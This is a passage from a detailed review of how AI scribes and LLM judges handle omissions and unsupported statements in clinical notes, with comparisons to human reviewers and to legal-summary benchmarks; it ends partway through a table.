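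Under the strict instruction, the model had to reject a candidate if there was any defensible reason to, for example because the wording was a normal documentation convention, the scribe had made a justified clinical inference, or the matter was clinically immaterial. It also had to reject if uncertain. Under the lenient instruction, it had to uphold anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if the problem was minor, arguable or only a matter of documentation practice.

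In the invented note about the woman on warfarin, a strict reviewer could excuse "It was decided to stop warfarin" as conventional clinical wording and the missing warning about black stools because such advice is routine. A lenient reviewer would have reason to flag both.

| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 121 (9.3%) | 32 (27.8%) |
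| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 230 (17.8%) | 63 (54.8%) |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 settling disagreements | Strict | 134 (10.3%) | 32 (27.8%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 1,023 (79.0%) | 111 (96.5%) |

With the lenient instruction, Claude upheld more than eight times as many candidates. Random variation between runs can't explain the increase, because it would have moved some verdicts in each direction, but 902 candidates went from rejected to upheld and none went from upheld to rejected.

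The experiment can't show which part of the instruction mattered most, because the two versions differ in several ways. They set different thresholds for error severity and treat documentation conventions differently, and only the strict version includes a rule for cases of doubt. A study that changed these one at a time could separate their effects.

The 96.5% also depends on how thoroughly the models searched for errors. The notes had an average of 11 candidate errors each, so a reviewer who upholds four out of five will flag almost every note. Fewer searches would have produced fewer candidates, and probably fewer flagged notes.

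The choice of model also mattered. Given the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 flagged almost twice as many notes as Claude. A panel of both models, with GPT-5.4 resolving disagreements, flagged 32 notes, the same number as Claude alone. Across the full census, GPT-5.4's decision matched Claude's in 531 of the 812 disagreements. The headline figure of "one note in three" therefore largely reflects how strict Claude is. If GPT-5.5 had been the only reviewer, it would probably have been more than half.

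NHS England requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions but, as Fox and colleagues point out, does not say how to calculate it. A supplier could truthfully report 28% or 97% for the same notes, depending on the standard it used. The standard behind a reassuring figure can also be hard to spot. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor that reported capturing 90.2% of relevant information, a figure that counts missing information as a defect only if it is major or critical.

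### Errors that survive a strict reviewer

The strict panel upheld some kinds of error far more often than others.

| Kind of error | Candidates reviewed | Upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measurement | 115 | 32.2% |
| Fabricated content | 395 | 24.6% |
| Wrong person or source | 135 | 20.7% |
| History written up as an examination | 225 | 8.0% |
| Omission | 1,284 | 6.1% |
| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 5.2% |
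| Plans or possibilities recorded as done or definite | 552 | 4.5% |

The errors at the top are easy to check and leave little to argue about. For example, one patient recalled a blood-sugar reading (HbA1c) of about 7.7%, but the note listed 7.0%.

To uphold a reported omission, a reviewer also has to decide that the missing fact belonged in the note, which gives a strict reviewer an extra reason to reject the report. Whether a note misstates a plan or possibility depends on how firmly its wording commits the writer. If a doctor says "we'll get an ECG" and the note just says "ECG", one reviewer may read this as a claim that the ECG was done and another as ordinary shorthand for a plan. A reviewer told to reject reported errors when in doubt will accept the second reading and reject the report.

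So strict review upholds the fewest candidates in the category that includes guesses stated as findings. Errors in this category can still be serious. Among the upheld findings, 46 fell into two groups where the note recorded a proposed test or treatment as if it had gone ahead. Using a written clinical rubric, the models graded 44 of the 46 as critical, meaning that the error could plausibly change a patient's care or safety. One of these notes recorded a choice between two antibiotics as prescriptions for both.

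The lenient instruction shrank these differences, most of all for text under the wrong heading. In the sample, the strict panel upheld 4.3% of these candidates and the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%. Most reviewers would want misplaced text moved, but it is hard to insist that it's an error when the information is correct.

Because the panel upheld so few omissions, Fox and colleagues checked whether it was rejecting real ones. They had GPT-5.5 classify the reasons behind 40 rejections. In 26 cases, the missing fact was immaterial or unnecessary in that kind of note. In ten, the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. One candidate was spurious, and the panel had wrongly rejected three. But GPT-5.5 had been part of the panel, so it was partly reviewing its own decisions.

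Readers could still miss the ten facts recorded elsewhere. If a penicillin allergy appears in the patient's history but not in the allergy section, the panel would count it as recorded, but a prescriber who checks only the allergy section would miss it. Other researchers have required a fact to be in the right section, so their omission counts will be higher.

Omissions made up 23.1% of the upheld findings, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits. Fox and colleagues attribute the gap to their way of counting, which may be right. But the strict instruction can't be the main cause, because omissions were only 31.1% of the sampled candidates before review and 28.2% of those the lenient reviewer upheld. The highest share under any of the four standards was 33.9%. Most of the gap must come from something else, such as how the models searched for errors, how often they found the same error,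 or the scribes themselves.

### When a reasonable inference counts as support

Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, argue that many supposed hallucinations are competent medical writing. They had a language model write notes from 100 transcripts, then scored the notes with two versions of an LLM judge. They work for Augnito Research, the research group of a company that sells clinical documentation software, and vendors have an interest in what counts as an inference rather than an invention.

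The first judge had to mark a claim as hallucinated unless someone had directly stated it in the conversation. The second could also accept paraphrases, equivalent drug names, standard summary phrases and any medically reasonable inference. The mean hallucination rate was 35.2% with the first judge, 9.1% with the second and 10.4% with human annotators. These are averages across the transcripts, so they can't be compared with Fox's figures, which are shares of notes.

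The experiment changed more than the definition of a hallucination, and part of the drop came from fixing plain mistakes. The first judge flagged "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", which means the same thing, and "lisinopril" because the patient had used the brand name, Zestril. Neither is an error under any reasonable standard. Unlike the first judge, the second could also consult a medical knowledge base, and it compared each claim with facts from every section of the note.

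The inferences are more debatable. Vachhani and colleagues reproduce a consultation with a man who has burning stomach pain and takes ibuprofen every day. The doctor orders tests, stops the ibuprofen and prescribes a drug to protect the stomach, but never names a diagnosis. The note's assessment begins "Peptic ulcer disease". The second judge accepted this as a valid inference from the man's symptoms, his ibuprofen use and the tests.

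An ulcer is a reasonable suspicion, and a doctor might well record it as one. Vachhani and colleagues call it a working diagnosis and illustrate their rule with "Likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease). But the note omits "likely", so a rule meant to allow the inference also allowed the scribe to state it without qualification. The second judge also accepted a plan to consider referring the man to a specialist if his symptoms persisted. This is standard care, but the doctor had not mentioned it, and a later reader would assume that the doctor had.

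Even a simple change of wording can add a fact. The man says he smoked for about 15 years, and the note records a "15 pack-year history". A pack-year means smoking a pack a day for a year, so the note implies he smoked a pack a day, though he never said how much he smoked.

Vachhani and colleagues conclude that the second judge is closer to the truth because its average nearly matches the human one. This is weak evidence, since a judge and a human could each reject 10% of claims without rejecting the same ones. The paper also gives two examples of false claims that both judges caught, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides. Neither claim appears in the note printed in the paper, so they are little evidence that the lenient judge would catch the subtler additions in that note.

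Still, the complaint about literal judges has independent support. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) compared an AI judge's verdicts with clinicians' labels and ruled on every disagreement. Most of the remaining false alarms flagged legitimate summarising, such as the standard phrases clinicians use for a normal examination. A judge needs to allow those phrases but also check that an examination took place. Otherwise, it would approve them in a note of a telephone call.

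### What clinicians made of the verdicts

Fox and colleagues do not favor either of their two standards and say that neither gives the true error rate. They tested the strict panel's verdicts against the judgments of two clinicians, a physician co-author and an independent clinician with no other role in the study. Each saw a shuffled mix of findings the panel had upheld and candidates it had rated important but rejected, without being told which was which.

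| | Upheld by the panel | Rejected by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Physician author | 20 of 21 judged genuine | 9 of 9 judged genuine |
| Independent clinician | 12 of 12 judged genuine | 4 of 4 judged genuine |

The first column suggests that the panel upheld few false findings, but the second suggests that it also rejected real errors, some of them serious. In one consultation, the doctor explained a warning sign of meningitis, a rash that does not fade under pressure. The note was worded as though the patient had such a rash, but the patient's rash did fade. Both models on the panel rejected this candidate error, but the independent clinician graded it critical.

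The panel rejected 1,697 candidates that it had rated important. If clinicians would accept nearly all of them, the census left out more than twice as many findings as it counted. But that estimate is based on only 13 candidates, two of which concerned the same exchange about medication, written up by two different scribes.

A bigger concern is that the clinicians, between them, judged 45 of 46 items genuine. That could mean nearly all the items were real errors, or that people tend to agree when shown a supposed error and asked whether it is one. The researchers could have tested this by including some made-up errors, but they did not.

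In other studies, clinicians have often disagreed with each other about errors. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Henry Bergman and colleagues, who asked ten clinicians whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. The clinicians' agreement beyond chance was only 0.24. *CARE* (2026) also reports that agreement varied among clinicians who labelled errors in medical summaries, with F1 scores from 0.44 to 0.80, where 1 means identical labels. One clinician's verdict on a dozen findings therefore can't establish how often such findings are genuine.

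In a separate study, Bergman and colleagues compared two ways of detecting errors in notes from an AI scribe made by their employer. The study covered 385 paired consultations in five countries. According to Fox and colleagues, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working unaided found them in 6.2%.

That gap could reflect a difference in standards, if the clinicians noticed the same problems and decided they didn't count, or a difference in detection, if they overlooked them. The distinction matters for safety because an error that a clinician considers and dismisses is less worrying than one they never notice. Fox's experiment avoids this ambiguity because the reviewer judged candidates that the searches had already found.

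There is also more evidence about the strict standard than about the lenient one. Clinicians accepted 32 of the 33 upheld findings they saw and every important one that had been rejected, so the strict count is probably too low by ordinary clinical standards. Nobody asked clinicians to judge a sample of the 889 extra candidates that the lenient reviewer upheld. In the closest check, the physician author reviewed ten omissions that the panel had rejected, thought the panel was right to reject eight, and couldn't judge the other two. Since the lenient reviewer upheld about three-quarters of everything the panel rejected, it would probably have upheld some of those eight. This suggests that the lenient count is too high, but most of the ten items showed only part of the note, and all were omissions.

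Fox and colleagues are therefore right that neither figure is the true rate. About three in ten notes contained a failure that survived a determined attempt to explain it away, and nearly all contained something a careful reader might want to change. A hospital worried about harm to patients needs a figure closer to the first, with the important findings that were rejected added back in, while a clinician who wants to know how much editing to expect would learn more from the second.

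### Simulated consultations and model reviewers

The census notes came from deployed products, but the patients were actors or characters in a script, and all the consultations were in English. Real consultations tend to be longer and messier. The study has no notes by clinicians for comparison, so it can't show whether the scribes made more errors than a doctor would have. It also doesn't show what a doctor would have corrected before signing.

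The count is also uncertain because models were used to find the errors. It leaves out any error that none of the 12 searches proposed, and nobody audited the 7,780 candidates that the importance filter removed. Omissions are a particular worry because AI judges detected them poorly in the companion benchmark by Fox and colleagues. The census's targeted searches may have done better, but the researchers did not measure how many errors those searches missed.

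Claude Opus 5 also reviewed candidates it had proposed itself. It rejected 90.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for GPT-5.5, so it doesn't seem to have gone easy on its own work. The researchers ran the full panel only once, so they don't know how much the 31.3% would change in a repeat run on the same notes.

The study took place at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI systems and stands to gain if hospitals follow the paper's recommendation to evaluate their scribes better. The census used none of Composo's products, and the researchers have published their prompts, the verdicts and the transcript evidence for all 618 findings. They did not name the three scribes, and they withheld the scribes' notes because some of the products' terms of service restrict publishing them. Outsiders can therefore run the same process on another scribe, for about $530 in model fees for a study of this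 size, but they can't recheck the original notes.

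## Tests with facts deliberately removed

The census can't show how many omissions its 12 searches missed, because nobody had a complete list of the omissions. Planting an omission avoids this problem. A researcher deletes one fact from a complete note and gives the result to a reviewer. If the reviewer finds nothing wrong, the researcher knows they missed the omission, whereas an ordinary audit would record the note as clean. Giving the same reviewer the intact versions of such notes shows how often they raise false alarms.

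Fox and colleagues built a benchmark of 500 pairs of clinical notes to test LLM judges, which are language models asked to find or grade defects in a text. Vendors and hospitals use such judges because clinicians can't check notes in large numbers. Each pair consists of a clean note and a copy with one planted error. The error is an omission in 298 pairs and an added or altered statement in the other 202.

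### Why clinicians' notes made a poor answer key

Several public datasets pair consultations with clinicians' notes, and researchers usually score AI notes against these. Fox and colleagues had a language model compare 98 of these reference notes with their transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, one that could change how a reader understands or manages the patient. The average was 10.7 per note in PriMock57, a set of UK consultations with actors as patients, and 7.1 in ACI-Bench, a set of simulated US visits.

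In PriMock57, 56% of all discrepancies, including minor ones, were missing facts. If a clinician left out an allergy and an AI scribe recorded it, comparing the two notes would make the scribe appear to have invented it. If both left it out, the comparison would not reveal the omission.

A single model audited the notes under a strict rubric, and PriMock57's notes are terse by design, so these averages don't mean that clinicians made seven to eleven mistakes per note. Terse notes are still a bad reference for grading, even when they are good clinical notes.

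*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (Hossain, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes 45 recorded rehabilitation sessions in which therapists wrote about one word for every thirteen spoken, leaving out most of the conversation by choice. A clinician's note can also contain findings that nobody said aloud, and an AI note would lose marks for omitting them.

Fox and colleagues therefore built their answer key from the transcripts:

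1. A model that had seen no note listed the facts in the transcript, with a supporting quotation for each.
2. Three more model checks looked for unsupported facts, trivial or missing ones, and any that could not have come from the transcript.
3. A model corrected the clinician's note against the list, which produced the clean note.

The researchers tested the first step on consultations they had written themselves, for which they already had lists of facts. It recovered 646 of the 650 facts. It also listed many more facts as required, 42 per consultation compared with the researchers' 24, so they kept only those whose absence a competent clinician would consider a deficiency. The corrections were less reliable, and 17 of the 98 corrected notes still failed the strictest check.

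### Deleting a fact from a note that repeats itself

A clinical note may record a penicillin allergy in the history, the allergy list and the reasoning behind a prescription. Fox and colleagues located every mention of 1,791 facts in the clean notes and found that 32% appeared more than once. Among the critical details that a scribe could plausibly get wrong, the share was 52%.

This made complete removal hard. Of 126 attempts, only 71 passed a check by two models from different companies. The others usually failed because a trace of the fact survived or because the note no longer read naturally. In an earlier version of the benchmark, the line "No clinical signs of pulmonary oedema today" still conveyed part of a finding the researchers thought they had deleted.

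They kept some of these partial removals and labelled them. The main tests use 293 omissions. In 150, the fact is completely gone from the note; in 86, a fragment remains; and in 57, the note still states the whole fact elsewhere.

### Eight judges and two kinds of error

The main measure is paired discrimination, which is how often a judge scores the flawed note below the version without the flaw. A tie counts as half.

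$$\text{paired discrimination} = \frac{\text{pairs where the flawed note scores lower} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{tied pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Random guessing gives a result of 0.5. One judge scored the flawed note lower in 27% of omission pairs and gave both notes the same score in 63%. Ties count as half, so its result was 0.27 + 0.315 = 0.585.

Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs, covering every combination of three choices. Each judge checked either support alone or both support and completeness, gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and answered either once or eight times.

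| Judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Added or altered content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes or no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| Support | Yes or no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 |
| Support | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 |
| Support | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 |
| Support and completeness | Yes or no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 |
| Support and completeness | Yes or no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 |
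| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 |

The first four designs unsurprisingly did badly on omissions, because their instructions didn't mention them. The other four were explicitly instructed to check whether anything important was missing, but the best of them reached only 0.634.

In a hospital, the judge would not have an intact version of the same note for comparison. When the judge saw only one note at a time, the best design flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of intact notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Two other designs flagged more than 40% of notes with an omission, but they also flagged 32% of intact ones.

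The results for added and altered content also held outside the benchmark, on a separate set of errors that physicians had labelled, where the best design scored 0.827. The omission results have no such outside check, because no independent clinicians have confirmed that the deleted facts belonged in the notes.

The near-chance results also come from judges that had no reasoning time and could write at most 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words). Allowing one judge to reason at length raised its score on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670. Changing the model also helped. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with minimal reasoning, flagged about 20% of notes with an omission and 2% of clean ones, so a single call to a better judge can perform above chance. It still scored far lower on omissions (0.683) than on added or altered content (0.961).

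### An absence leaves no text to point at

Fox and colleagues' explanation is that a false statement gives the judge something to check. If a note has the wrong dose, the judge can compare that line with the transcript. If the note omits the dose, a judge asked only "is anything missing?" has to pick the dose out of the transcript on its own and then search the note for it.

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had found the same weakness outside medicine. They gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, then asked which were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best model had an average F1 score of 71.2%, which combines the share of missing items it found with the share of its answers that were right.

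Three of the models then had to find inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of missing lines. They scored nearly 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. Their scores were 56.9% lower on average when they had to find omissions. Putting a visible marker wherever a line was missing raised scores by an average of 35.7%.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism these models use to relate pieces of text to one another, because a gap contains nothing to attend to. The marker experiment fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since a marker also shows the model where to look and how many lines to find. None of the models is newer than mid-2025, so the scores are not a reliable measure of what current models can do.

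Omissions are harder to find in clinical notes than in *AbsenceBench*, where the two texts are identical apart from the gaps and an ordinary file-comparison program could find every one. A note rewords the conversation and properly leaves most of it out. Marking the gaps doesn't solve this, because placing a marker requires knowing what is missing.

### Rewording, voting and prompt optimisation

The easiest remedy is to change the judge's instructions. Fox and colleagues' company, Composo, already used a judge whose prompt said that omissions were not errors. Deleting that exclusion did not help. Adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, while false alarms stayed at 12.1%. Fox and colleagues still call this judge unusable because false alarms exceed their 10% limit. A hospital that could tolerate a few more false alarms might find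 it usable, but its paired score was only 0.556.

Voting did little. Asking a judge eight times and combining the answers added an average of 0.036 to paired discrimination on omissions.

The researchers also tried GEPA, a program that runs a prompt, has a model study the mistakes, rewrites the prompt and keeps the new version if it scores better. One rewrite gained 5.2 points on the 20 consultations used to select it but scored 2.3 points below the original prompt on 47 new ones. Another passed the selection test and gained 0.4 points on the new consultations, far less than the variation between runs.

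The word limit may have hurt GEPA's performance. In an earlier search, the winning prompt told the judge to list the transcript's facts and check them one by one, but the limit left no room to do so. When Fox and colleagues later gave the judge room to reason with the same prompt, the paired score rose from 0.546 to 0.669.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

That prompt became one of two methods that partly worked. It runs as a single call and scores the note out of 10. If at least two of three runs give less than 10, it flags the note. The other method, which the researchers designed themselves, is a pipeline of separate steps:

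1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. Another model removes weak or duplicate facts and grades how much each of the others matters, which leaves about 38.
3. The judge looks for each fact in the note and decides whether it is there.
4. The system flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

| | Pipeline | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
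| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact and its importance | A score |

The pipeline's last step flags a note if any critical fact is absent, rather than if its overall coverage is low. One missing fact out of 38 lowers coverage by less than three percentage points. Clean notes averaged 95.3% coverage and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%, so any coverage cut-off either misses most omissions or flags many clean notes. In a smaller test with false alarms held at 2.1%, flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6% of omissions, while a coverage cut-off based on the same verdicts caught 7.6%.

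Most of the improvement seems to come from making the judge give a separate verdict on each fact. When an ordinary judge received the pipeline's list of facts but still gave one overall score, its paired result rose only from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler version of the pipeline, with a separate verdict on each fact, reached 0.786.

The pipeline could have an unfair advantage because it resembles the way the researchers built the benchmark. Fox and colleagues respond that a cruder fact-by-fact method, which used different prompts and had a different model list the facts, ranked the pairs about as well. A physician also reviewed ten of the 35 notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, and sided with the pipeline on all ten. The physician didn't know which method had given which verdict, but was an author of the study. The researchers settled on both flagging rules after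 seeing some results, so the rates may be somewhat too favorable.

The pipeline is poor at finding false statements, because adding one to a note leaves coverage unchanged. It scored 0.661 on added or altered content, well below all eight ordinary designs. Anyone who uses it also needs to fact-check each claim.

In 57 notes, the deleted fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. The pipeline flagged none of these and the single call flagged only four. These notes are arguably complete, but the surviving mention was nearly always under a different heading, where a reader might not look. Checking coverage section by section might catch these cases, though Fox and colleagues have not tried it.

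Any fact the first step leaves off the list also goes unchecked. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested how well models of increasing size could judge whether an item belonged on a list and how well they could write the whole list. Judging scores rose from 0.60 to 0.77, while listing scores stayed lower, rising from 0.26 to 0.48. Listing is easier with a transcript because the model can find the facts in the text, which is probably why Fox's extraction step missed only four of 650.

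Hossain and colleagues used a similar list to repair notes. Their system extracts the medical concepts in a transcript, finds those with no close match in the draft and tells a model to add each one that the transcript supports. In every test, the repaired drafts captured a larger share of the content clinicians had recorded, with gains of up to 7.08 percentage points. These gains don't show whether the notes became better, because the system adds missing concepts without checking whether they matter, so it could add a missing allergy along with a lot of clutter.

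### What the rates would mean for 1,000 notes

Strict review confirmed an omission in 87 of the 565 notes in the census, or 154 per 1,000. Suppose a hospital ran both methods on 1,000 such notes, the other 846 notes were sound, and the benchmark rates applied.

| | Pipeline | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission found | 154 × 24.6% ≈ 38 | 154 × 36.9% ≈ 57 |
| Notes with an omission missed | 116 | 97 |
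| Sound notes wrongly flagged | 846 × 2.7% ≈ 23 | 846 × 6.2% ≈ 52 |
| Flags that are correct | 38/61 ≈ 62% | 57/109 ≈ 52% |
| Unflagged notes with an omission | 116/939 ≈ 12% | 97/891 ≈ 11% |

More than half of the flags would be correct, so they would be well worth following up. The lack of a flag would be much less informative, because 12% of the notes the pipeline passes still have an omission, compared with 15.4% of all the notes.

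These numbers are only illustrative because the benchmark rates did not hold on real scribe output. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from the census. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of those in which the census had found nothing. The single call flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. At those rates, the pipeline would find 80 of the 154 omissions and flag 190 other notes, while the single call would find 131 and flag 374 other notes.

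The main reason is that the benchmark's clean notes are unusually complete. The pipeline marked an average of 2.0 facts as absent from each vendor note, compared with 1.1 on the benchmark. Some of the apparent false alarms are probably real omissions, since the census cleared notes using a strict definition of an omission. When the pipeline flagged a note with a verified omission, it identified what appeared to be the same missing fact about three-quarters of the time.

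Before its threshold was reset for the vendor notes, the single call had a false-alarm rate of 30% to 71%, depending on which scribe had written the notes. The reset lowered false alarms to 5.2% and detection to 32.2%. Per 1,000 notes, that is about 50 omissions found and 44 other notes flagged by mistake. A hospital would have to reset the threshold for its own notes.

### Evidence from other AI judges

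*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges could tell complete from incomplete chatbot answers to patients' medical questions. It compared three models with clinicians' assessments on two datasets, MedExpert and HealthBench. The study measured AUC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen incomplete answer below a randomly chosen complete one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Excluding one circular comparison, AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66.

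If a hospital had used such a judge to decide which answers clinicians should read, the clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

The judge often reached the correct verdict for the wrong reasons. When it and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case about exercise in pregnancy, the clinician marked the answer incomplete because it lacked a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge cited missing advice on when to seek help and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia. Counting matching verdicts would have credited the judge with finding the missing warning about weights, which it had not identified.

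This task differs from checking a note because there is no transcript, so the judge has to know what a good answer would contain. The study didn't test false statements, so it can't show that judges find those easier. But it supports Fox's finding that prompt changes can make a judge flag more without making it more discerning. Adding worked examples and an instruction to look for gaps raised one model's F1 from 0.07 to 0.61. DeLucia and colleagues overstate the case when they describe AUC as flat throughout, because the same change raised that model's AUC from 0.53 to 0.63 and lowered another's from 0.64 to 0.58.

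Some studies appear to show that AI judges are good at finding omissions. According to Fox and colleagues, Hussain and colleagues (2026) got higher F1 scores for omissions than for hallucinations in a study of mental-health chatbots. Fox and colleagues attribute this to the task and the metric, since F1 depends heavily on how common a defect is. HealthBench shows how large that effect can be. There, 77% of the answers were incomplete, so a judge that called every answer incomplete would score

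$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.77 \times 1}{0.77 + 1} \approx 0.87$$

The best judge in DeLucia's valid comparisons scored 0.83. A high F1 for omissions may therefore only reflect how common omissions were, although nobody has shown that this explains Hussain's result.

Raw agreement has a similar problem. DeLucia and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the medical model OpenBioLLM-70B agreed with human annotators on missing content 89% of the time, but in their own tests the same model was close to chance. If most answers in the earlier study were complete, a judge could have agreed with the annotators by rarely flagging anything as missing. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites an audit of 21 AI judges in which raw agreement was 33 to 41 points higher than chance-corrected agreement.

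### Human reviewers and automation bias

People also miss planted omissions. In a second 2025 study, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary-care physicians to review AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Each physician saw 18 drafts, four of which contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physician's edits removed the errors before sending (PCMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*).

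Medical Economics reported that most physicians missed significant errors. According to Fox and colleagues, they caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. People may therefore not share AI judges' particular weakness on omissions. But 20 physicians with four faulty drafts each had only 80 chances to catch an error, too few to rule out a moderate difference between the two error types. They were also reviewing short messages without a transcript.

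Reviewers did better in two other studies cited by Fox and colleagues. In *CARE*, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions in medical summaries. In a study by Shen and colleagues (2026), 12 radiologists found an average of 61.8% of the words missing from radiology reports, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. A missing word often leaves a broken sentence, which is much easier to spot than a missing fact. These percentages can't be compared directly with those of the AI methods, because Fox and colleagues don't report how often the reviewers flagged text that had nothing wrong with it.

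The same design would suit legal drafts. A researcher could delete the fraud exception from a complete liability clause and count how many lawyers put it back.

Human review can work very well when errors are visible. *For the record* reports that review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions in a fluent AI draft are usually harder to notice than misheard words, which often look odd on the page. In simulations, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each AI draft, which may be more time than a busy clinic allows.

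Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and it may grow as reviewers get used to an accurate AI scribe. The MHRA, the UK's medicines and medical-device regulator, included a scribe among the seven products in its AI Airlock programme. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) concludes that users may scrutinise a consistently accurate system less over time, so human oversight may be inadequate as a "fixed" safety control. The conclusion draws on case studies and workshops, and the report's summary gives no measure of how far or how fast scrutiny falls.

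An automatic omission check could add to the problem if clinicians took an unflagged note to be complete and read it less closely. In the example above, the pipeline passes 116 notes with an omission. Whether the check made patients safer would then depend on how many of the omissions in those notes clinicians would have caught without it but now miss.

The unchanged drafts in the pilot by Taylor and colleagues were hard to interpret because edit records alone can't show how closely clinicians read. Deliberately removing facts from a practice set of drafts would help, because a physician who returned one of those drafts unchanged would certainly have missed an omission.

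## Benchmarks of legal summaries and contract clauses

Most research on omissions in AI-written legal text uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard scoring method. Summaries of court judgments resemble clinical notes in that a scorer can compare each one with its source. Contract clauses are harder to score because a clause can lack an exception that no source document mentions.

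### Scoring the arguments in a judgment

Common scoring methods can overlook large gaps in a summary. *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (Datta, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) uses several measures to score summaries of Indian judgments. One is the share of names in the summary (of people, organisations and places) that also appear in the judgment. A summary that named the parties correctly but gave none of the court's reasons would score 100%. Another measure counts the pairs of words that a summary shares with one written by a legal practitioner. This penalises missing content, but it gives word pairs from the ruling no more weight than pairs from the background.

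*ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025) bases its score on the parts of a legal argument. It uses 1,049 Canadian cases in which annotators labelled the sentences that state an issue (a legal question before the court), a conclusion (the court's answer) or a reason (the court's justification). In one example, about a car accident, the issue was that the drivers claimed damages from each other, and the conclusion was that the plaintiff was 90% at fault. Sentences of these three types make up only 7.7% of the judgments but 66.5% of the human-written summaries, so a model has to find a small amount of essential text in a long document.

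The scoring has four steps:

1. GPT-4o splits each important argument into single facts.
2. An LLM judge looks for each fact in the summary and marks it as covered, missing or wrong.
3. The share of an argument's facts that the summary covers is the score for that argument.
4. The average of those scores is the score for the summary.

Suppose a judgment has two facts in its issue, one in its conclusion and four in its reason, and a summary includes every fact from the issue and conclusion but only one from the reason.

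$$\text{ARC score} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{2}{2} + \frac{1}{1} + \frac{1}{4}\right) = 0.75$$

The summary covers only four of the seven facts, or 57%. Its score is higher than that because the conclusion, which contains one fact, counts as much as the reason, which contains four. A summary can therefore omit most of the court's reasoning and still score fairly well.

Elaraby and Litman had eight small open models summarise the cases. Average scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.73, while the human-written summaries scored 0.98. The models left out 28% to 47% of the facts and misstated 3% to 6%. They covered conclusions better than issues or reasons, and tended to cover less when the important arguments came later in the judgment.

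Omissions were clearly the main reason the important facts didn't reach the reader. But these figures don't compare omissions with every kind of false statement, because the method only checks a list of facts from the judgment. If a model invents a precedent unrelated to any fact on the list, the invention counts as neither missing nor wrong. The human score is also high partly by construction, because the important arguments appear to be the ones in the human summaries.

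The scores are only moderately reliable. With GPT-4o as the judge, they correlated at 0.59 with the average ratings of two legal experts on 87 summaries. The experts' agreement with each other, corrected for chance, was also limited, at 0.46. It rose to 0.61 only after Elaraby and Litman dropped the three summaries on which the experts differed most. The models tested date from 2024 and have at most 14 billion parameters. Coverage generally improved with size, so larger current models probably omit less.

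### A correct holding without its reasons

A case in *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a benchmark based on Korean court work, shows why a summary should include a court's reasons as well as its conclusion. In 2002 South Korea's Supreme Court considered a mortgage contract signed by a plaintiff who had had a low IQ since childhood, had no formal schooling and relied on family for help. The court ruled that the contract was void because the plaintiff lacked the capacity to make the decision. The lower court had reasoned otherwise, and the Supreme Court sent the case back, explaining why appearing in person and signing the papers did not prove that the plaintiff understood them.

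One summary in the benchmark correctly states that the contract was void but omits the lower court's reasoning, the Supreme Court's reply and the evidence about the plaintiff's capacity. A lawyer whose client had also signed in person would not learn from this summary that the court had already dealt with that objection. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the 13 models tested, accepted the summary as accurate.

The researchers wrote the incomplete summary themselves, so the test can show whether models recognise such summaries, but not how often they produce them. Each model answered yes or no to whether a statement was appropriate. For the omission tests, the researchers had removed something legally essential from some of the statements.

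| Defect in the summary | Average accuracy of the 13 models | Accuracy from always giving the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | 86.3% | 58.2% |
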